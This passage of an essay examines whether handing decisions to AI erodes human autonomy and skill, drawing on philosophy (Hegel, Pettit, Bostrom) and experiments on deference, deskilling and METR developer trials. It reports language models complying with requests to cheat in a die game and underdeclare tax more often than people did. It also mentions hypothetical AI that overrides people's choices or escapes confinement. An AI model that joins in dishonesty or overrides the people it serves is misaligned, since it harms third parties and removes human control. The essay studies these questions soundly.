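3. People will hand more and more decisions to AI, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer them and will resist decisions by people.

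The third assumption carries most of the argument, and it conflicts with the first. Suppose that a decision turns out with value *A* if the machine makes it and *H* if the person does, and that she places a value *v* on deciding for herself. It makes sense for her to hand the decision over only if

*A* − *H* > *v*

If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, then *v* is larger than any possible gain, at least for the decisions that shape her life. She would be right to keep making those decisions herself, however capable the machine became. Krook's third assumption can therefore be true only of people who care less about autonomy than Krook thinks they should, or who do not notice they are losing it.

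The second possibility is more plausible. Say the machine's career advice is worth 80, her own judgment is worth 75, and she values deciding for herself at 10. The machine's advantage is only 5, so she decides. But she also lets the machine handle hundreds of smaller matters, and after ten years without practice her judgment is worth only 65. The machine's advantage is now 15, so she lets it decide. Each choice was reasonable when she made it, though she might have refused the whole sequence if offered it at the start. This version of the argument requires judgment to decay without use, which researchers can test.

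Comparing *A* with *H* also assumes a standard for judging which decision is better. Bookkeeping has such a standard, but choosing a husband or a career does not have one in the same way. What counts as a good outcome there depends partly on what the person cares about, which she may find out only by choosing. In other cases, the act of choosing matters in itself. A birthday present that a machine chose may suit the recipient better but mean less to her.

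Even where the machine does know best, a person can take its advice and still keep the right to refuse it. A patient who always follows her doctor's recommendations, for example, can still refuse the next one. Krook's scenario requires people to lose that right, and the fourth assumption is meant to explain how they would.

Krook's model for this is conservatorship, the American term for a judge appointing a guardian to run an adult's affairs. In the best-known case, the singer Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021, although she was well enough to tour the world. Krook imagines AGI placing all humans under a conservatorship for their own good.

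Courts, however, impose conservatorships only on people they consider unable to manage their affairs, and Krook notes that they treat this as a last resort. They do not impose one just because a broker would invest someone's money better. For the analogy to hold, the legal test would have to be whether a person decides better than a machine, rather than whether the person can decide, and no adult would pass it. The Spears case is also weak evidence about a perfect guardian, because her father was not one. It shows how long a person can remain under someone else's control after demonstrating that she can work and plan. She could at least ask a judge to end the arrangement, but if AGI were everyone's guardian, there might be no independent judge to ask.

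Institutions could reach a similar result without a court. An insurer might refuse to cover the accounting firm for any month in which a partner overruled the agent. The partners would keep their formal right to decide, but losing coverage would make it too risky to use.

Krook tests the argument on self-driving cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Some people therefore ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining, and asks where such restrictions would end.

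A fairly natural place to end such restrictions is where a choice endangers only the person making it. Bad drivers injure other people, which has always justified limits on who may drive. Whether a party is worth a small risk to the passenger is her own concern, and can't be settled with accident figures. A car that decided for her would disregard something she cares about. This casts doubt on Krook's claim that the scenario involves no failure of alignment. If autonomy is worth more than any reward, a machine that takes it away is not acting in people's best interests. But people may also give up autonomy because they find deciding tiresome, as the LessWrong participant feared when describing an adviser that respects a wish for a quiet life.

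Krook also claims that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. He cites the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His account is good evidence that observers misread people who had to fear the whip, but it does not show that someone kept comfortable by a machine is secretly miserable. The case against that person's situation would be stronger if it did not depend on her being unhappy.

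### How a master comes to depend on a servant

A famous argument by the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel suggests how the owner of a willing slave could come to depend on it. In a short passage of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel imagines two self-conscious beings who each want the other to recognise them as independent. They fight, and one gives in for fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman. The bondsman then works on things, and the master merely enjoys them.

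The master's victory disappoints him because he wanted recognition from an equal but gets it from someone he regards as an instrument, so Hegel calls it "one-sided and unequal". It also leaves him dependent on the bondsman, both for his standing as master and for everything he enjoys. The bondsman has to restrain his own desires to shape things for somebody else, and the things he shapes last. He sees his own thought in them and discovers that he has a "mind of his own".

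*The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, applies Hegel's account of master and slave to automation. Coeckelbergh argues that we remain masters but become "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones, and that this is a greater problem than the enslavement by robots that writers often warn about. We are vulnerable because we rely on technology to do what we no longer do, and alienated because it stands between us and the world we used to work on directly. Coeckelbergh counts repairing a machine as this kind of direct work, because repair requires practical knowledge, but he does not count supervising one. By this standard, a partner who approves the agent's accounts is a master in Hegel's sense. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is less of one, because the surgeon still performs much of the action.

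Only the master's half of Hegel's story carries over easily, since the accounting partners can lose their skills whether or not the agent gains anything. Hegel's bondsman finds his independence through fear and service as well as work, and there is no evidence that a bookkeeping agent has been through anything similar. Hegel therefore gives no reason to expect the servant to take over. The masters could become helpless without anyone becoming powerful, as happens in Forster's story.

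Coeckelbergh also questions the habit of thinking about technology in terms of masters and slaves, while granting that it draws attention to power and unemployment among people. When the accounting partners become helpless, the company that rents them the agent gains bargaining power, but the agent does not. Calling the partners masters and the software their slave leaves out their relationship with the supplier, which is the one that can hurt them.

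*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to Hegel. The main thing wrong with a master is that he dominates a slave, and his failure to get what he wanted matters less. If today's AI agents cannot be wronged, this objection does not apply to their owners, and only the harm to the owners themselves remains. The objection would still apply to anyone who gains power over those owners.

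### Whether comfortable dependence is unfreedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom explains what could be wrong with comfortable subjection even if nobody suffers. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody can interfere with her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to answer to her interests. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does as he likes but is still unfree, because he depends on the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. Krook similarly defines a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power.

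Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* that people would not be free if a superintelligent machine had the power to interfere in their lives as it chose. This would be true even if the machine were kind, just as a pet with a kind owner is still not free.

People can get what they want and still lack freedom, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they have nothing to complain about. Isaiah Berlin pointed out the problem with equating the two. If being free just meant that nothing frustrated your desires, a prisoner could free himself by learning to love his cell, and Huxley's rulers would be liberators. Pettit adds that if being free just meant that nobody interfered with you, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone. In both cases the person has adjusted to somebody else's power without reducing it.

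The reply is stronger if it concedes that such people are unfree but denies that this matters. A woman who is healthy, loved and busy with her garden may reasonably ask what she would gain from non-domination. Part of the answer is protection in case her provider changes. If there were a 1% chance each year that it would turn against her or neglect her, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty years would be about 39%. Even someone who cares only about satisfying her preferences therefore has a reason to want some power over her provider. The remaining disagreement is about a provider that is certain never to change. Pettit's view implies that she would still lack something important, but it is harder to say what that is without the danger.

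Much then depends on what keeps the machine kind. If its kindness is its own character, which nobody can alter, it resembles Pettit's kindly master. If people wrote its goals and can still rewrite them, it is more like an official who has to obey the law. People would be dominated only in the first case, even if the machine gave the same help in both. Vinge expected competition to remove rules of this kind and doubted that a superhuman machine would stay confined, so he would probably have expected the second case to turn into the first.

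Another reply is that everyone already depends on others to survive. Few people in a modern city grow their own food or generate their own electricity, and few feel like slaves of the farmer or the power company. But Pettit does not object to dependence as such. No single farmer can starve a city, because shops can buy from others and farmers depend just as much on their customers. A power company may have no competitor, but regulators limit what it can charge and whom it can cut off. These protections separate ordinary dependence from domination, and people who rely on an AI provider could lack all of them. The accounting firm is already close to this position, because its supplier would hardly notice losing one small client.

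Dependence can also be harmful without domination. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate, so a failing air supply cannot. Forster's characters die mostly because nobody can repair the Machine. A city that relied on several competing AI providers under strict regulation would have little to fear from domination, but if they all ran on the same software, one fault could stop everything. Protecting against such a breakdown requires spare capacity and people who know how to manage without the system.

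Critics of Pettit have argued that his standard of freedom is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson points out that a large enough group could always overpower any individual, so on a strict reading nobody has ever been free. Defenders can answer that a crowd doesn't have that power until it finds a common purpose and organises itself. This answer works reasonably well for human crowds, but it would not help people who live alongside a single machine, or many copies of one that could act together at once.

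### The hopeful case

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what life would be like if people had solved the problems of safety and politics and machines could do everything better than humans. In what he calls shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have plenty to do, such as raising children, keeping fit and furnishing a house. In deep redundancy, even these efforts become unnecessary, because a machine would be a better parent, a drug would replace exercise, and an AI would choose furniture that people liked better than their own choices.

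Keynes feared that people would not know what to do with their leisure, and Bostrom takes a harder version of that worry seriously. He answers it with five things that could still make life good, and the first three concern what people feel and do. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people are too quick to dismiss. The second is the quality of experience, since people could spend their time appreciating beauty and understanding difficult ideas. The third is activity they enjoy for its own sake.

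The fourth is artificial purpose, which games already provide. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but she has adopted a goal that requires her to use a club, so no machine can achieve it for her. The last is entanglement with other people and with tradition. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute. Similarly, descendants may want to honour their ancestors themselves.

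This is a good answer to the claim that people without necessary work must end up like the characters in *The Machine Stops*. It also weakens Krook's third assumption, because in a life full of such purposes it often makes sense to do things oneself, even if a machine would do them better. Hobbies could also preserve some independence. A country where many thousands of people grew vegetables, sailed by the stars and kept accounts by hand for fun would cope a little better when its machines failed, though amateurs could not feed a city.

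However, people could enjoy all five goods and still lose them whenever a machine or its owner decided to take them away. Pettit would ask about this risk first, but Bostrom sets it aside. *Deep Utopia* shows that a life of complete dependence could be worth living, though it assumes that people have already solved the political problems that determine whether such a life would be secure.

### Whether it is wrong to make willing servants

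The machine's own interests matter only if it has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Nobody knows whether an AI system will ever have moral status, but one that did would be a slave in the full sense even if it served willingly.

Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that creating a being that wants to serve could be permissible. If engineers designed a person who loves doing laundry, she would spend her life doing what she most wants to do and would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say how they would have harmed her. She would not have chosen her desires, but neither did the rest of us, whose desires came from evolution.

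In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe designed to dive happily into the sun for a small gain in scientific knowledge. The probe gets what it wants, but it values its own life far too little because that suited its makers. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who create AI with a moral status like ours should give it self-respect and the freedom to examine and reject its values. Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing such beings to serve us would violate their autonomy even if they served gladly.

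*Brave New World* is a useful test of Petersen's argument. Like Petersen's machines, Huxley's factory-bred workers enjoy their jobs and would not have existed without the design. Anyone who thinks the makers wronged these workers needs to explain why making a contented machine with the same moral status would not wrong the machine.

Under Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal, an AI that is free to reject its values may decide to stop serving people. If people are not allowed to correct it, they will depend on its goodwill, which is the situation Pettit and Sparrow warn about. Schwitzgebel and Garza also suggest avoiding this conflict by not building machines whose moral status is in doubt. People can keep full control of a machine that clearly has no interests of its own without wronging it. Following this suggestion would require a way to tell which machines have interests, and there is no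 agreed test for systems with anything like the abilities Vinge imagined.

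## Experiments on when people delegate and what it does to their skills

Krook's argument about lost autonomy is most plausible if people hand decisions to machines without much scrutiny and their own judgment then weakens from lack of use. Researchers have tested both conditions by recording how closely people check a machine's work and how well they perform after it is taken away.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

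In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people in three experiments seven questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

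In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, those without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71% correctly when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the questions, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who worked alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect even when the advice is wrong and researchers reward accuracy.

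Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over one step, such as a multiplication, and keeps control of the rest. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some of those who followed it would have answered ten cents without help. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

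On average, though, people did better with the chatbot than alone, scoring about 51% if half its answers are right and half wrong. If they used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would raise their scores as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better judge can be sensible. The participants' mistake was that they hardly distinguished the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

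People can get better at rejecting wrong advice. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, it is unclear whether the money, the feedback or both helped. Even with both, regular users of the chatbot got only 41% right when it gave wrong advice, while people in the same group got 64% right when they had to answer alone.

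These results matter for the accounting partners, who save money only if they catch the agent's mistakes. If the agent gets half the books wrong and a partner catches a fifth of those, 40% of all the books still go out with errors. If she catches 42% of them, the figure is 29%. A partner who knows bookkeeping should do better than volunteers facing trick questions, but how much better depends on how carefully she checks.

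### Better advice, less checking

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how closely professionals examine applications when an AI advises them. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and select candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which choices were right. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which one they had. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

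Recruiters with any of the algorithms did better than those with none, but among the imperfect algorithms, the 75% one led to better decisions than the 85% one. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the recommendations less often. Their advantage is statistically clear on a scale that factors in recruiters' confidence in each decision, but less certain on a simple count of right and wrong choices. Some accounts exaggerate the result. In one, published by Big Think, the business professor Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than recruiters with no AI, but in Dell'Acqua's own figures they decided better.

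A small model explains why better advice can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Given the algorithm's recommendation, the candidate is good with probability *P*. If she simply goes with the likelier answer, she is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of *P* and 1 − *P*. She can also study the application closely, which costs her *C* in effort and reveals the truth. It makes sense for her to look closely only if

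min(*P*, 1 − *P*) > *C*

Let *C* be 0.10. If the algorithm is wrong in 11% of cases, she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If engineers reduce its error rate to 9%, she stops checking, and 9% of her decisions are wrong. Her payoff rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91, but her employer gets more bad hires. The problem therefore arises when the person who checks doesn't bear the full consequences of a mistake. If a right decision were worth twice as much to her, she would start checking again.

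The model assumes that people who look closely always find the right answer, so distrusting the algorithm does no harm. In the experiment, distrust sometimes led to worse decisions. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the algorithm that was 75% accurate, but worse with the perfect one, because they overrode it more often.

### Delegating something dishonest

People may also avoid looking closely at what a machine is doing because they would rather not know. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had to delegate the reports to a simple computer program. About 75% stayed honest when they had to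 write down which number the program should report for each roll, about half when they chose example data to train it on, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second experiment, about 600 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever controls they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the controls were vague. This suggests that people did not delegate in order to disguise cheating, though many used the machine that way once they had delegated.

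In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or for a language model. They asked both for similar amounts of cheating in the die game. In a game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare slightly less (83% of income, against 85% for human agents). The agents' responses differed much more than the instructions. When asked to cheat fully, people complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 together complied in about 60% of cases in the tax game and 95% in the die game. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance most. Newer models may behave differently, but the gap is a small, measurable example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear could happen if AI replaces people who might refuse, such as clerks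 told to falsify an election count.

### Turning down good machines

People also refuse help that would benefit them. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, because they had seen it make mistakes. This was true even when the algorithm made fewer mistakes than a human forecaster. In a later paper, the three found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

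People were also reluctant to delegate in the newer experiments. After trying the die game or the tax game both ways, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' later experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. But they had little to gain by delegating, because writing instructions for ten die rolls saves hardly any effort. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 people used the chatbot once or never. These people scored no higher on an intelligence test than the regular users, but they trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking more.

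People may also delegate less when the fee for help is higher. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. Solving a puzzle earned one point, and 82 of the participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct place of one object for a fee of 0.10 or 0.18 points. They asked for help 6.7 times on average at the lower fee and 3.3 times at the higher fee, though usage varied so much that the evidence for this difference is weak. Of the 82, 33 never asked for help.

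Even professionals can be wrong to distrust AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts.

These results are compatible with cognitive surrender, because aversion depends on seeing the machine fail. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, participants weren't told which answers were wrong. When the researchers told them in the third, they rejected more bad advice. In daily life, people see plenty of errors and may keep using AI anyway. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this among 51 daily chatbot users, although anyone put off by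 errors would not have been in the sample.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics, some with GPT-4 and some with only their books and notes. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in an exam where no one could use it. A third group used a version that gave hints from their teachers instead of answers. They scored 127% higher in practice than the students without AI and about the same in the exam.

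Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that AI help worsened adults' independent performance within 15 minutes. In their first experiment, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning. This group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the group without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

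Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, since people who struggled with fractions could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this bias by testing everyone without help at the start. The AI group solved 71% of problems and the group without AI solved 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. The difference in skipped problems (10% against 7%) could be chance.

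Liu and colleagues also report lower scores and more giving up in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. They suggest that AI accustoms people to immediate answers. Participants may instead have been annoyed to lose the AI's help halfway through a dull task, especially since they were paid the same whether or not they solved anything.

People with more at stake in the subject also learned less with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used, by writing two short programs with it in 35 minutes. Half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write both programs on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group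 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, but it did help them finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had made more errors, and they probably learned to spot errors by fixing their own. A person who supervises an AI needs this skill. If bookkeeping is similar, juniors who learn the trade alongside an agent will be least prepared for the work that remains, which is reviewing the agent's output.

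*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-quoted MIT study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, provides weaker evidence. In the study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of its members could not quote from an essay they had just written. Critics, including Liu and colleagues, object to the small sample. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which ChatGPT users had to write alone and people who had written alone could use ChatGPT. The comparison that bears on lasting effects therefore rests on nine people in each group. Lower brain activity during assisted writing also shows only that people were doing less of the work at the time.

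### Designs that protect skill

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on mathematics problems and what they retain. It argues that calculators did not have this effect because students still had to work out how to solve the problem, whereas a chatbot can do that reasoning for them. If so, people who use AI but still do the reasoning themselves are likely to keep learning.

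Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How developers used the assistant | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
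| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Developers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. If the approach caused the difference, it would protect a skill for very little extra time. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

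The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Participants who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers (61% of those with access) later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which makes a difference in ability less likely, but they may still have differed in motivation.

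Wu and colleagues find that when people ask AI for help may matter more than how often they ask. People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no difference. The randomized part of the experiment gives weaker results. After the AI was removed, people who had never had it placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.32 more for people who had had cheap help. Both groups were equally accurate by then, but the group with cheap help took longer over each puzzle.

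The strongest evidence for any protective design comes from Bastani and colleagues, because they randomly assigned students to the tutor with hints. But a tutor that withholds answers protects only students who do not look for them elsewhere. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. Teachers can similarly watch students in a classroom, but not while they do homework.

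### Airline pilots and flying by hand

Experiments with a few minutes or weeks of practice can show how people fail to acquire a skill. To study how experts lose one, researchers need a job that machines took over long ago, such as flying airliners. Autopilots are not AI in the current sense, but they have flown most of the average airline flight for decades, and researchers can use simulators to safely test how well pilots fly without them.

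In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann published a study of 126 airline pilots who landed by hand in a simulator without the usual computer guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, strayed further from the correct path. Lack of practice is the most natural explanation, although the two groups also fly different aircraft and the study did not assign pilots to the groups at random.

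A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks, which suggests that just sitting in front of a working system is poor practice for taking over from it.

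Pilots seldom need these skills, but when they do, they need them immediately. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not recognise that they had put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

### When a lost skill matters

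Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Few accountants can work out a square root on paper, and their clients are no worse off. Whether a skill is worth preserving depends on how much time and effort practice takes, how likely people are to need the skill, and how much they would lose without it.

The accounting firm could have its juniors keep five clients' books by hand. At eight hours a month for each client, this takes 480 hours a year, or $12,000 at $25 an hour. Suppose that if the firm lost the agent and nobody could do its work, the firm would lose $200,000 in departing clients. The practice then pays for itself if the yearly chance of this is above 6%. That threshold is lower if doing the work by hand also saves some of the agent's fee. The partners may still decide against it, because some of the benefit would go to other firms that later hire the juniors.

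The experiments help little with such a calculation because they did not measure how quickly people could recover. Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people in the same session they used the AI in. Somebody who is six percentage points behind after fifteen minutes might catch up in another fifteen or fall further behind with every month of use. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, but a university course is much shorter than a career.

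*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between the two main kinds of data. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people but do not show what those people could do without AI. An employer could narrow the gap by randomly assigning some new staff to work without AI one day a week and testing all the new staff after a year.

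## What is seen where AI is already in use

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has twice paid software developers to do part of their normal work without AI. The trials were designed to measure how AI affects their speed and did not test their skills. The second trial ran into a problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay.

### Slower with AI and convinced of the opposite

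*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which covered the AI tools of February to June 2025. The trial's 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

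Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing requests, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

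The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, which is far more capable, and it might not have appeared even in 2025 among people working on unfamiliar or smaller projects. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant to delegation, because people who cannot tell whether a machine saves them time may hand over work without saving any. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which could be reason enough to use it, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the lower effort explained the slowdown.

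### Developers who would not go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It paid them $50 an hour and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
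| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not establish that AI made anyone faster. METR still thinks it probably did, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

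Missing tasks can distort the result a great deal. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total time by half, from 38 hours to about 19. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI and very weak evidence of how large that benefit is. It attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but acknowledges that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 probably contributed. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that people who cite the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain have misread it.

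### Usefulness or dependence

Bowley concludes that developers have become so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. METR's explanation is that they expect it to save them a lot of time. The refusals fit both accounts, which is easier to see with a little notation. Let *t*₀ be the time a developer needed for a task before she used AI, *t*₁ the time she would need without it now, and *a* the time she needs with it. Giving up AI for that task costs her

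*t*₁ − *a* = (*t*₀ − *a*) + (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

The first bracket is the time AI saves her compared with how long she used to take, and the second is the time she has added by getting out of practice. Suppose a task used to take her ten hours and takes four with AI. If she could still do it in ten without AI, giving it up adds six hours. If she now needs thirteen, giving it up adds nine, three of them from lost skill. She might turn down METR's offer in either case, and we can't tell from her refusal how much of the total comes from lost skill.

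One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison suggests that AI is useful rather than that the developer has become unable to work without it, since people who take taxis can generally still walk. But developers who regularly use AI may not find out how well they can work without it until it is unavailable.

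Ten developers took part in both trials, and METR has released the data from each, so researchers could compare how long these developers took without AI in each trial. The comparison would be rough, because the sample is small and the developers had become choosier about which tasks to submit. Without it, the trials provide no direct evidence of deskilling.

A developer can also become dependent on AI without losing any skill. If her employer sets deadlines on the assumption that a task takes four hours with AI, she may lose her job for taking ten without it, even though she works as fast as she did before AI. Giving up AI would then hurt her badly if she did it alone, but much less if everyone else had to stop too. If the whole profession had lost its skills, stopping together would not help. This distinction matters to anyone worried about an outage that affects all firms at once.

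Another way to gauge how much people would mind losing AI is to ask what they would pay to keep it. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, an AI model estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. Employees' answers also do not measure how useful the tools are to the firm, because most of the extra output goes to the employer and employees may be willing to pay partly to avoid tedious work.

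### How much faster people work with newer AI

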